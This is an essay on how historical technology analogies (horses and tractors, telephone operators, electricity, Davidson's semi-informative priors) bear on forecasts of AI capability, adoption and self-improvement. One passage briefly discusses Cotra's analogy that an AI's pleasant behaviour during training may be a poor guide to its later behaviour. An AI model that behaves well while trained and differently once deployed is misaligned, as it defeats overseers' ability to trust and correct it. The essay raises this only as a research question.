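# Historical Technology Analogies and AI Capability: Narrow Superiority, General Intelligence and Self-Improvement

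## What is compared and what is predicted

People often forecast what artificial intelligence (AI) will do by comparing it with older machines, usually engines, aircraft, electric motors or telephone exchanges. AI here means machine-based systems that perform tasks which typically need human intelligence, such as writing text or recognising a face. The forecaster looks at how the earlier technology (the source case) turned out and predicts that AI (the target case) will turn out similarly in some respect. Two people can start from the same history and reach opposite forecasts, often because they are predicting different things.

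Tractors surpassed horses at pulling farm machinery, but they could not reproduce as horses did. Horse-drawn combines, which reap and thresh wheat in one pass, had existed since the 1880s, but each needed a large team. The tractors of the 1930s and 1940s easily pulled a redesigned combine, as White (2008) recounts in *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*. *Horse v. Tractor*, a 1930 article in the Auckland *Sun*, lists eight advantages of animal power, the fourth being that a farmer can raise replacements. If a farm horse lived 15 years on average, about a million foals a year would keep the American horse population level. Horses also ate feed grown on the farm. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) describes the complaint that farmers who had once "grown" their power and fuel now had to buy both from machine and oil companies.

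Comparing only how hard each could pull would have missed all of this. It also mattered less than the horse's defenders hoped, and the tractor replaced the horse anyway. Olmstead and Rhode calculate that tractors, their fuel and their repairs made up about 6 percent of farm production and living expenses in 1955.

So the comparison raises two questions about AI. What can we learn from the record of past machines about a machine that nobody has built yet? And what do people leave out when they announce that a machine is better than humans at a task?

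### Capability, adoption and work

An analogy with an older technology can support a prediction about capability, about adoption or about labour. Capability is what a system can do under test conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines it in nearly the same way, for people as well as machines. Adoption is the use people and organisations actually make of the system. The effect on labour is what then happens to jobs and wages.

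The American telephone network shows how long it can take for a machine to replace workers after it becomes able to do their job. Human operators once connected every call by plugging wires into a board. The mechanical switch that could do this job dates from March 1889. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919, and replaced its last local operators, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in June 1978. Someone who knew for certain in 1889 that the switch worked could not have predicted the 1978 date from that fact.

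Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, ask why AT&T took so long to automate telephone switching. Several of the usual answers don't apply, because AT&T had capital, enormous scale and its own equipment factory, and was already testing automatic switches in the 1900s. They give two reasons. First, operators were central to the whole business, so changing the switchboard also meant changing equipment, pricing, billing and customer relations. Second, automation paid off mainly in big places. A telephone exchange with *N* subscribers has *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible connections between pairs, which is 4,950 for a village of 100 subscribers and almost 50 million for an exchange of 10,000. Manual switching therefore became unmanageable in cities long before it caused problems in villages, and much of the population lived near small rural exchanges. The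 switches also improved over those decades, so capability was not quite constant during the slow adoption.

Long delays are not inevitable, though. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that hybrid seed corn spread quickly where it suited local conditions, because farmers could plant it without reorganising the farm, and that antibiotics spread quickly without much change in medical practice.

*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) used census records to compare American cities that switched to dial telephone service at different times. After a city switched, the number of women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. Ten years later, women who had been operators before the switch were less likely to be working, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. But the next cohorts of young women found work at the same rate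 as before, in jobs such as typist, secretary and restaurant worker. Neither the date of the invention nor the speed of its spread would have revealed this difference.

The telephone network is a useful case for predicting how quickly firms will reorganise around AI, but it is close to worthless for predicting what AI will be able to do. We can't tell from a switch that connects calls whether some other machine will write software.

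Forecasters do slide from one kind of prediction to another, most often when they compare AI to electricity. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts about AI that would match people at nearly all cognitive tasks, describes a dispute between those who expect such systems to spread fast and those who expect regulation, liability and slow-moving organisations to hold them back. Electricity produced no measurable gain in productivity for decades after its introduction, which those who expect slow adoption can read as a warning. Those who expect fast adoption answer that even technologies that transform the economy can be expected to show a lag, and that AI is already spreading much faster than electricity did, with the chatbot ChatGPT reaching 100 million users within two months. Both readings concern adoption and give no reason to think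 that AI's abilities will stop improving or improve rapidly.

One argument from the fast camp links capability to deployment by proposing that a sufficiently capable system might remove the obstacles to its own adoption. In that case, past lags would be a poor guide. This could well be right, but it is a premise about capability, and the history of electric motors is not evidence for it because no motor could redesign the factory that used it.

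### Some vocabulary for AI

In AI, a model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Most current models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, and they are set by training rather than written by hand. The training procedure runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the target, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

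A language model learns in this way from text. Bengio and colleagues divide the process into two main stages. In pre-training, developers train the network on billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the result, for instance through reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs developers want and penalises the others. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, much of it for compute. "Compute" can mean the chips, software and data centres that do the calculating, or the number of calculations. It also matters after training, because newer "reasoning" models do better on hard problems by using more of it for intermediate steps before they answer.

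An agent is, roughly, a model connected to tools such as a web browser, a file system or other programs, which it uses to pursue a goal through many steps with little human supervision. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) concludes that the field has no widely accepted definition, so two people may disagree about whether a product is an agent even if they agree on every fact about it. The paper builds on a proposal to treat being an agent as a matter of degree along five components: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time.

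Most claims about AI capability rest on benchmarks, which are standard tests. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) breaks a benchmark down into a set of tasks, a dataset and a metric that reduces performance to a single number. If the test questions were in a model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination, its score will be too high. Even without contamination, a score holds only for the conditions of the test. Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap" between how well systems do on benchmarks and how useful they are in practice.

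Farmers faced the same gap with the steam traction engines of the late nineteenth century. The engines had impressive horsepower, but they weighed more than 30,000 pounds, and White writes that they tended to get stuck in the mud in all but the driest soils.

### Four properties that come apart

"Better than us" can cover at least four different properties.

Narrow superiority is performance above the human or animal level on one task or a small family of tasks. It is common and old. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's examples of bats, which read sonar echoes better than people, and calculators, which beat people at arithmetic. The paper's own main example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that outplayed humans at chess and could do nothing else.

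General intelligence is competence across a wide range of tasks, including the ability to learn new ones. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that it comes in degrees and varies along many dimensions, so a system can have a good deal of it and still fail at something a child finds easy. They also think other animals, such as apes, presumably have some.

Self-reproduction means that a system makes more working systems of its own kind. Tractors do not reproduce themselves in this sense because people and factories make them, although the novelist Samuel Butler argued in *Erewhon* (1872) that a machine can have a reproductive system even if people are part of it.

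Self-improvement means that a system improves its own design or the design of its successors. This differs from practice, which makes a violinist better at playing without changing how the violinist is designed. If the improved system then makes the next improvement, the process is recursive self-improvement.

The six cases below have these properties in different combinations.

| | Narrow superiority over humans | General intelligence | Self-reproduction | Self-improvement |
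|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Yes, at arithmetic | No | No | No |
| Bacterium | Yes, at making living cells from sugar and salts | No | Yes | No cell redesigns itself, but the lineage adapts |
| Mule | Yes, at hauling | Some, at an animal's level | Almost never | No |
| Horse | Yes, at pulling and running | Some, at an animal's level | Yes | No horse redesigns itself, but the lineage adapts slowly |
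| Game program that learns by playing itself | Yes, at its game | No | No | Improves its play, but not its design |
| Present-day language model | Yes, at many tasks | Broad but uneven | Its software copies easily, its hardware does not | In part, with people involved |

The mule is the most useful animal for this comparison. Like calculators, mules can be capable and exist in the millions without reproducing themselves, as long as someone else has a reason to keep making them. A mule is the offspring of a male donkey and a mare. It can find its footing, learn a route and refuse an order, and it has more endurance than a horse, according to *Radiographic Appearance of the Fore Digit and Carpal Joint*, a veterinary study of mule foals. But mules are usually infertile. Donkeys have 62 chromosomes and horses 64, which leaves the mule with 63, and these pair badly when its body tries to make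 eggs or sperm. *Chromosome study of a fertile donkey x mare hybrid* (Barasc, Calgaro and colleagues, 2018) reports an exception, a mule in Morocco that gave birth to a healthy male. Still, American farms had about 5.4 million mules in 1930, according to *Horse v. Tractor*, and nearly all of them were born to a donkey and a horse.

Bacteria are the opposite case. In 1988 the microbiologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* in flasks of sugar solution. Each day 1 percent of every population goes into a fresh flask and grows back a hundredfold, which takes about 6.7 doublings, as Lenski explains in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*. Random mutation supplies all the variation, and the variants that grow faster take over the flask. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* reports that the populations were still adapting after 61,500 generations, although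 biologists might once have expected them to reach their best form within a few thousand. They improved steadily without any intelligence. This kind of improvement does depend on reproduction, so the columns of the table are not independent of each other. Selection cannot improve mules in this way, for example, because they leave no line of descendants.

AlphaZero, a game-playing program that the company DeepMind presented in 2017, started with only the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and became stronger than any human by playing millions of games against itself. It improved itself in the sense that its own games were its training data, but DeepMind's engineers had written the learning procedure and chosen the shape of the network, and playing changed neither. The same training method worked for all three games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each, and the one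 that mastered chess could not play Go.

Language models are the hardest to classify. They are broader than Deep Blue, since the same system can pass licensing exams in law and medicine, write working software and answer doctoral-level science questions. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence runs to late 2025, still call their abilities "jagged" because the same systems also failed at some basic tasks. Reproduction is partial. A computer can exactly copy a trained model, which is a file of numbers, but the copy cannot run without chips and electricity, which the model does not make. Self-improvement is partial too. In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it used its R1 model to improve smaller models. The stronger model does contribute to the others, but because distillation requires one, it cannot by itself push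 the best models further. In DeepSeek's case, people also decided which models to train and on what data.

Complete superiority over people may bring self-improvement with it. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965, in a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, that a machine able to far surpass any person at every intellectual activity would also surpass people at designing machines, since that is an intellectual activity too. It could therefore design a better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. But the argument requires superiority only at design, so it would also apply to a machine that was brilliant at designing AI and hopeless at law or chess. Whether self-improvement requires general intelligence therefore depends on what designing AI involves. It may be a narrow enough task for a machine to master on its own, or it may draw on so many other abilities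 that only a broadly capable system could do it.

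## When a past case is evidence about a new one

In an argument from analogy, a familiar case (the source) and an unfamiliar one (the target) share a feature, A. The source also has another feature, B, so the target probably has B too. In 1785, the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid used this kind of argument to suggest that other planets might have life, as the Earth does, because they also orbit the sun, turn on their axes and, in several cases, have moons.

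The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives Reid's argument as an example of very weak support, even though every similarity on the list was real. Counting the similarities and subtracting the differences doesn't show how strong an analogy is, because some similarities are irrelevant, and only someone who knows the subject can tell which. For example, the philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments, but nobody would conclude that congruent line segments gather in groups because white swans do.

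A similarity between two cases can even weaken an argument from analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple organisms could live on Mars. Mars is colder today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, which makes it more like Antarctica now. But cold hinders life, and the Antarctic microbes survive in spite of it. The analogy therefore supports life on ancient Mars better than life on Mars today.

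In 1966, the British philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed three conditions for arguing by analogy from a past case (the source) to a new one (the target). The two must resemble each other in observable ways. In the source, the shared features must be causally connected to the outcome being predicted. No known difference between the cases may affect the features essential to that connection. For example, physicists once developed the theory of heat conduction by comparing heat to a flowing fluid. Conservation of the fluid was central to the theory of fluids, so on Hesse's account the analogy became unacceptable once physicists discovered that heat is not conserved.

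Paul Bartha's 2010 version allows more kinds of connection. Bartha requires a "prior association", meaning a clear link in the source case between the shared features and the outcome, which may be causal, statistical or mathematical. Bartha also requires that there be no "critical disanalogy", or known difference in the features on which the link depends.

The looser version allows Benjamin Franklin's argument about lightning. In 1749 he listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and the crack it makes. Pointed metal attracted electricity in the laboratory, so Franklin predicted that it would also attract lightning, and wrote "Let the experiment be made." His argument has a problem under Hesse's causal condition because he had no causal explanation linking the twelve properties to the thirteenth. But the properties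 had reliably gone together, and that was a good enough reason to test the prediction.

Franklin could test the prediction by putting up a rod, but someone forecasting what AI will do in fifteen years has no such experiment and must rely on the analogy for much longer.

### Two technology analogies

Telephone operators make a fairly good source case. Feigenbaum and Gross found that AT&T was slow to replace them largely because so much else in the business depended on their work. If a large insurer's business depends on its claims handlers in the same way, then by analogy the insurer will need years to replace them even after an AI system can handle a claim from start to finish.

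This argument passes Bartha's first test because two economists investigated the delay and traced it to a feature that the insurer shares. The rapid spread of hybrid corn also fits their explanation. The second test is harder to pass because an AI system, unlike a telephone switch, might remove some of the obstacles itself, for instance by rewriting the insurer's software. The argument is decent, but open to challenge on this second point.

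Here is a bad argument from a past case. A route-finding program can do only what its programmers worked out how to do. An AI model is also a computer program, so it will never do anything its programmers couldn't have worked out themselves.

However, the route-finder is limited because people wrote every rule it follows, not because it is a computer program. A neural network learns instead, so it differs from the route-finder in the feature that caused the limit. AlphaZero's engineers could not have beaten it at Go, let alone written down how to play as it does. Trained models may still have limits, but the route-finder is no evidence about what those limits are.

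Slow adoption is caused by companies, contracts and customers, while capability depends on the machine itself. Machines have changed more since 1920 than the other three have, which is probably why the analogy about adoption is better than the one about capability.

### Reference classes and the choice among them

Even a good analogy rests on one case. Forecasters who want a probability look for a reference class, a set of past cases whose record helps them estimate the chance of a new outcome. For example, a car insurer has no accident record for a new customer, so it looks at how often similar drivers crash.

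Past cases can be similar to a new one in different ways. A 19-year-old who drives a delivery van around a quiet village is a teenager, a professional driver and a villager, and these groups have different accident rates. Choosing which group to use is what philosophers call the reference class problem. A narrow class, such as teenage village van drivers, may contain too few people to have a reliable record, while a wide one includes many drivers whose records are irrelevant to this one.

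The same problem arises with AI. A system as capable as a person could be classed with long-standing goals of science, technologies that transformed work, or hard problems in computer science, and some people think AI is too different from earlier machines to belong to any class. With so many options, someone can start with a conclusion and then choose a class that supports it. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* gives a simple example of this kind of argument: AI might do more harm than good, as cigarettes do, and governments regulate cigarettes, so they should regulate AI. An opponent of regulation could compare AI to the printing press instead.

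Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, made the best-known version of this complaint in 2024. He criticized people who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe for comparing future AI to an alien species, an engineered virus, nuclear weapons and the sorcerer's apprentice. Barnett argues that these comparisons make people feel they have a specific model of how AI will behave, even though nobody has given them one.

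Barnett also thinks that people choose analogies selectively. The researcher Ajeya Cotra compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but maul you as an adult. Barnett sees no reason to prefer the chimpanzee to a golden retriever except that it suits the conclusion, and notes that people who accept the chimpanzee comparison quickly find flaws in comparing AI to a toaster or a map application. Barnett doesn't object to analogies that explain or illustrate an idea. But someone who wants to use one as evidence should search for all the relevant cases, including the inconvenient ones, and work out a base rate.

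Several readers disagreed. One objected that the golden retriever is the more selective example, since people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species, and each took a long time. Barnett replied that researchers don't breed chimpanzees for good behaviour, whereas training does select AI systems for it. Both points are fair, but people can argue at length about which animal is the better comparison without learning anything about AI.

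Other readers doubted that anyone can think about a machine that doesn't exist yet without comparing it to something that does. Barnett's sketch of the future has AI systems "born directly into our society" and filling human-shaped roles, which made one reader think of children. Barnett had labelled that passage as a picture, not an argument, but the reader reasonably replied that an explicit comparison is easier to criticise than an implicit one.

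The most useful reply was that an analogy can be judged only by the particular point it is used to make. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and the comparison works even though fields are not made of string. Cotra's point was that a pleasant manner early on may be a poor guide to later behaviour. In the chimpanzee, this is roughly because a kind upbringing does not remove inherited dispositions. The analogy raises the good question of whether training leaves anything similar in a neural network, but we can answer it only by studying neural networks. Barnett is therefore right that the comparison is weak evidence, though it can still be worth making, as the readers argued.

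### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Barnett asks for a deliberate search through past cases. Tom Davidson had tried something close to that in March 2021, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*. Davidson wanted to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive, defining it as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. The paper considers someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI. Each year this person learns how much effort has gone into the research and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asks what chance they should give AGI of arriving by some later year.

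Davidson begins with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If the sun has risen on each of *N* days and you know nothing else about it, the rule puts the chance of a sunrise tomorrow at (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). Laplace treats each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes at the start that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After 64 years without AGI, each counted as a failure, the chance of another failure is 65/66, which leaves a 1/66 chance of success in the next year. Applying the rule year by year from the end of 2020 gives a 20 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

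Before any evidence comes in, the rule puts the chance of success at 50 percent in the first year and 91 percent within ten years. Both figures would have been unreasonably high for AGI in 1956. Counting in months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99 percent, though nothing about the research has changed.

Davidson's solution is to let the forecaster choose the first-year chance, *p*. After *n* years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is

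1 / (1/*p* + *n*).

Setting *p* = 1/2 and *n* = 64 gives Laplace's 1/66. The full formula also has a parameter for how quickly failure should lower the estimate, and the version here uses Davidson's preferred value.

Take *n* = 70, for the years from 1956 to 2026, and *p* = 1/300. The chance for the next year is 1/370, or about 0.27 percent. To get the chance over ten years, we multiply the chances of failing in each of them:

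369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379.

The intermediate terms cancel. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of at least one success, 10/379, or about 2.6 percent. If *p* is 1/50 instead, the same steps give 10/129, or about 7.8 percent.

| First-year chance *p* | Years from 1956 until AGI is as likely as not | Chance by end of 2036, seen from end of 2020 | Chance by end of 2036, after 70 years of failure |
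|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 49 | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 999 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

The choice of *p* matters more than anything else in the table, and Davidson takes it from four reference classes that disagree. The first contains ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. Davidson lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years to complete, and estimates *p* at 1/300 conservatively and 1/50 optimistically. Technologies that transformed work and society are much rarer. If there have been two in history, *p* should be below about 1/130.

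Another class is meant to catch absurd results. Davidson supposes that researchers in 2020 were pursuing ten transformative technologies. If each had a first-year chance much above 1/100, we should expect implausibly many to arrive within a decade. The last class consists of notable mathematical conjectures, which people had solved at a rate of about one in 170 per year, according to data from the research group AI Impacts.

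Davidson considers the conjectures the least relevant of the four classes, although they have the best data. The class he considers most relevant has a hand-picked list of successes. This is the reference class problem again, and the formula doesn't solve it. But two people who disagree about AGI can use the formula to find out whether they chose different classes and how much difference that makes.

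Davidson used values of *p* from 1/1000 to 1/100, and the central value of 1/300 gave about a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2036. Counting effort in researcher-years instead of calendar years raised the central estimate to 8 percent, and counting growth in compute raised it to 15 percent, because both quantities were growing fast and each year therefore counted as more trials. A weighted mixture of these versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible, gave 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Davidson set the weights by intuition. Less favourable inputs lowered the 2036 figure to 1 percent, and more favourable ones raised it to 18 percent. Davidson made these forecasts in 2021 and deliberately ignored most of what was then known about AI.

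In the last two columns of the table, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls by more than a third in every row between the end of 2020 and the end of 2026. The calendar-year formula's only new input is that another year has passed without AGI, so its result would be the same if AI research had stood still since 2020. The versions that count researchers or compute would reflect growth in those, but still not what the systems can do.

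Forecasts that do take progress into account have moved toward earlier dates. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a large survey of AI researchers in 2023 gave 2047 as the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task, 13 years earlier than a survey taken in 2022. Prediction markets and models based on compute now centre on the 2030s. These forecasts have their own problems, and the wording of a survey question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years, but the dates have consistently moved earlier.

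Davidson called this gap a weakness and expected it to make near-term estimates too high, because the systems of 2021 were far from AGI. By 2026, the gap more likely makes those estimates too low.

One reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to the method by the research organisation Epoch AI, raised a more basic objection. The reader argued that the "first trial" of building AGI is not a clear-cut event, so it can't have a sensible probability. Davidson's defence is that nobody has to take the trials literally. Choosing a first-year chance of 1/300 amounts to saying that AGI was as likely as not to arrive within 299 years of 1956, and people can have reasonable opinions about that. This answers the objection fairly well, but it also shows how much the result depends on one opinion.

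The method is most useful against the argument that decades of failure prove AGI is remote. With *p* at 1/300, seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance of AGI only to 1/370, a drop of less than a fifth. Anyone who wants a much lower number must either have believed from the start that AGI would take many centuries or bring in evidence that the formula leaves out.

### Jumps in past technologies

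Reference classes can also help us judge whether a capability tends to grow smoothly or in jumps. AI Impacts looked for jumps in 37 technological trends, such as the length of bridges, the size of ships and the power of explosives. It measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equalled. By 2020 AI Impacts had found ten events that clearly delivered more than a century's worth of progress, including the first nuclear weapon and the George Washington Bridge of 1931, which nearly doubled the longest span in the world.

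So enormous jumps do happen, and not always because of a new scientific principle. But AI Impacts chose many of its trends because someone expected a jump in them, so its tally overstates how common such jumps are in technology generally.

*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, October 2026) uses a more uniform class of cases, drawn from about 1.74 million product records from two distributors of electronic components. Each capability is one number on a data sheet, such as the clock speed of a memory chip. For each year, M'Hamdi and Jeong took the value at the top 1 percent of new products, or at the bottom 1 percent where lower is better. The frontier was the best such value so far, and an advance was a gain of more than about 26 percent in the frontier from one usable year to the next.

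Progress came in bursts. In 29 closely examined capabilities, 49 of the 63 episodes of advance lasted a single observed year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first gain supplied on average 79 percent of the total improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale. Most products were far from the frontier. In the typical capability, only about 1.5 percent of records came within a quarter of it.

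Some of this lumpiness comes from the measure. A best-so-far record can only stay flat or step upward, and a gap in the data can make several years of improvement look like one step. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge both problems but did not compare their results with what smooth progress would look like under the same measure. Their threshold is also far lower than the one AI Impacts uses, which is a century of progress. A technology can move in steps of 30 percent for decades without producing a jump that AI Impacts would count.

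M'Hamdi and Jeong tested whether the advances could have been predicted, using data on 204 capabilities. One statistical model used only the frontier's level, its recent changes and the time since its last advance. The other added twenty indicators of the surrounding market, including competition among manufacturers, the number of new products and movement among ordinary ones. For each test year from 2005 to 2023, they fitted both models only to earlier years and then used them to estimate the chance of an advance. This produced 2,393 predictions per model, and an advance occurred in 262 of those cases.

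The extra indicators made the forecasts worse. M'Hamdi and Jeong scored each model by how often it gave a higher chance to a case with an advance than to one without, so random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The model with the extra indicators scored 0.042 lower on average, and scored lower in 15 of the 19 years. It was also overconfident. Its forecasts between 20 and 30 percent averaged 24 percent, but advances followed in only 10.7 percent of those cases. That is almost exactly the rate across all the predictions, so forecasts in this range did not identify cases where an advance was more likely than average.

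The simpler model was more accurate than its rival, with an average squared error of 0.0980 against 0.1048. But a forecaster who knew the overall rate and gave every case an 11 percent chance would have scored about 0.0975, slightly better than both. The history of the frontier may help somewhat in ranking which capabilities will advance next, but it did not produce trustworthy probabilities.

These numbers should not be applied to AI, because the data cover electronic components and lack the prices and sales that might have explained when manufacturers improve a specification. Even so, the forecasting conditions were favourable, with well-defined capabilities, nearly two decades of test years and a target only one step ahead. Using the history of technology to predict the year of AI's next leap is harder, and there is less data to base the prediction on.

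### Extending the curve

Forecasters who look decades ahead often extend a curve instead of examining individual cases. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) collects some of these forecasts. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams noticed how regularly coal extraction had doubled, and generalized this into a law of acceleration for all technology. He later applied the law to human thought, and predicted in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

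A more cautious forecast failed too. Theodore Modis, a forecaster and prominent critic of such predictions, prefers S-curves, which rise slowly, then quickly, and then level off. In 2005 he fitted one to the spread of the internet and concluded that use would settle at around 72 percent of people. Fisher and Severini put American use at around 92 percent and still rising. Modis had presented his figure as a rough notion, not a scientific result, but the error shows how hard it is to predict where growth will level off while it is still under way.

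There is a mathematical reason for this. Long before it levels off, an S-curve with ceiling *L*, growth rate *k* and midpoint *t*₀ is very nearly

*L* · e^(*k*(*t* − *t*₀)),

which is an ordinary exponential. If we double *L* and move the midpoint later by (ln 2)/*k*, the expression does not change at all. Early data therefore fit a ceiling twice as high just as well, or one ten times as high. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects human and artificial intelligence to merge in the 2040s, accepts that each single technology follows an S-curve, but holds that new technologies take over from old ones so that overall progress stays exponential. Kurzweil has described the quarrel with Modis as one about how long the curves will take to flatten. Data from the steep part of a curve cannot settle that.

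Fisher and Severini conclude that disputes over whether AI will transform society depend more on beliefs about history and technological change than on technical facts, and that those who think the transformation is inevitable carry the heavier burden of proof. Their argument about inevitability is persuasive. But they chose Adams and Modis as their two examples and don't count how many long-range forecasts came true, so their critique also has a reference class problem.

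The failures are also easier to explain than general pessimism about forecasting would suggest. Adams gave no reason why thought should grow at a rate he had learned from coal, so his argument fails Bartha's first test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats trends in compute as a predictive signal on the ground that they follow from the economics of hardware. A forecaster who knows what has been driving a curve can at least check whether that cause is still present. Research progress, for example, depends on both productivity and effort. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years, but progress would hold steady if research effort doubled over the same period, and speed up if effort grew faster than that.

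## Horses and engines

People who expect AI to replace human workers often use horses as an analogy. Horses are a better source case than Henry Adams's example of coal because historians have explained in some detail why the number of horses rose and then collapsed. The rise lasted much longer than the collapse, and for most of that rise, people who thought machines would make horses useless were wrong.

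Canal building in England began to grow quickly around 1750. A horse towing a barge can move about fifty times the load it can pull in a cart, so some observers expected canals to put most carrying horses out of work. They assumed the amount of freight would stay the same, a mistake economists call the lump of labour fallacy. For a canal to employ more horses than the road beside it had, traffic would have had to grow more than fiftyfold, and it is unclear whether that happened anywhere. But cheap transport brought much new freight, and the country as a whole still needed at least as many horses as before.

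Railways were a more direct threat. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester at the start of 1830, the year their railway opened, and by 1833 only one was left. In 1831 the owner of a coach service predicted "annihilation", and this was roughly correct for coaches on that route. But trains only ran between stations, and horses had to take passengers and goods the rest of the way. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

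Farms in the United States had 4.3 million horses and mules in 1840 and 21.6 million in 1900, according to census figures in the US Department of Agriculture table *Horses and Mules*. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Labor in the Second Machine Age*, call this a sixfold increase, but it was closer to fivefold. Railways explain only part of the growth. The human population grew about four and a half times over the same period, and farmers needed more horses because they had more land to plough. Olmstead and Rhode note that American farmers kept adding cropland until 1920.

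### How tractors became general

The gasoline tractors of the 1900s were huge machines modelled on steam ploughs. They could plough, break up soil with a harrow, and drive a stationary machine through a belt. But they could not cultivate (weed between rows of growing corn or cotton) or power a machine they were towing. A farmer who bought one still had to feed horses all year for the other jobs. These tractors were partial substitutes for the horse. A general substitute, meaning a technology that can replace an animal or a worker in nearly all of its economic roles, was not yet available to farmers in 1910.

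International Harvester, which made tractors, told customers in a 1915 booklet that they would always have to keep some horses for light jobs. In 1924 it brought out the McCormick-Deering Farmall, the first general-purpose tractor that could cultivate among row crops. The Farmall was also one of the first tractors with a power take-off, a spinning shaft that let it run harvesting equipment as well as pull it.

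In 1932 the manufacturer Allis-Chalmers introduced pneumatic tyres on its new tractors. The tyres made tractors useful for hauling, let farmers drive them between scattered fields, and in some uses raised pulling efficiency by as much as half. Smaller changes, such as better air filters, also mattered. Roy Bainer, an agricultural engineer and early tractor owner, recalled that without them his machines lost power and needed valve repairs within a year.

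Farmers took up the new designs quickly. General-purpose tractors made up 38 percent of sales in 1935 and 85 percent in 1940. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses, though many kept them. In 1940 about 23 percent of farms had a tractor, and four-fifths of those also had horses or mules.

Horses lost their last farm jobs slowly. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports a survey of the work the remaining animals did in 1956. Farmers still used them to plant about 12 percent of the acreage sown with corn and cotton planters, but only about 2 percent of the acreage sown with grain drills. Two-thirds of the farms that worked their animals did so on fewer than ten days in the year. International Harvester had therefore been right about the light jobs for forty years, but by 1956 those jobs gave the animals little work.

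### How fast the horses disappeared

Andy Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in the essay "Horses" (December 2025) that 90 percent of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. According to other accounts, the population in 1950 was 70 percent below its peak. The two figures can't both be right, because a 90 percent fall from the 1930 level would have left the population at least 90 percent below its peak.

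The table sets the USDA census counts beside Olmstead and Rhode's estimates of how much of the pulling power on farms came from tractors.

| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Compared with 1920 | Tractors' share of pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 million | | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | −25% | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | −45% | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | −70% | 88% |
| 1959 | 3.0 million | −88% | 97% (in 1960) |

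The 70 percent figure is right. The population fell by 60 percent between 1930 and 1950, and only neared 90 percent below its 1920 level at the end of the 1950s. Csorba uses a different official series and finds similar declines of 44 percent from 1920 to 1940, 46 percent from 1940 to 1950, and 57 percent from 1950 to 1958.

Writers also disagree about the peak, usually because some count only farm animals. In 1920 another 2.1 million horses lived elsewhere, mostly in cities and mines, which brings the total to the 27 million that many people quote. Comparing that total with the 4.3 million of 1840 slightly exaggerates the growth, since the 1840 figure covers only farms.

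Non-farm horses did disappear about as fast as Jones says. Olmstead and Rhode put their number at 3.45 million in 1910 and 380,000 in 1925, a drop of 89 percent. A likely reason is that most city horses only hauled loads, so a truck could replace them without also being able to weed corn.

The decline on farms was fairly even in absolute numbers. Farms lost 6.3 million horses and mules in the 1920s, 5.0 million in the 1930s, 6.3 million in the 1940s and 4.7 million in the next nine years. The percentage lost grew because fewer animals remained.

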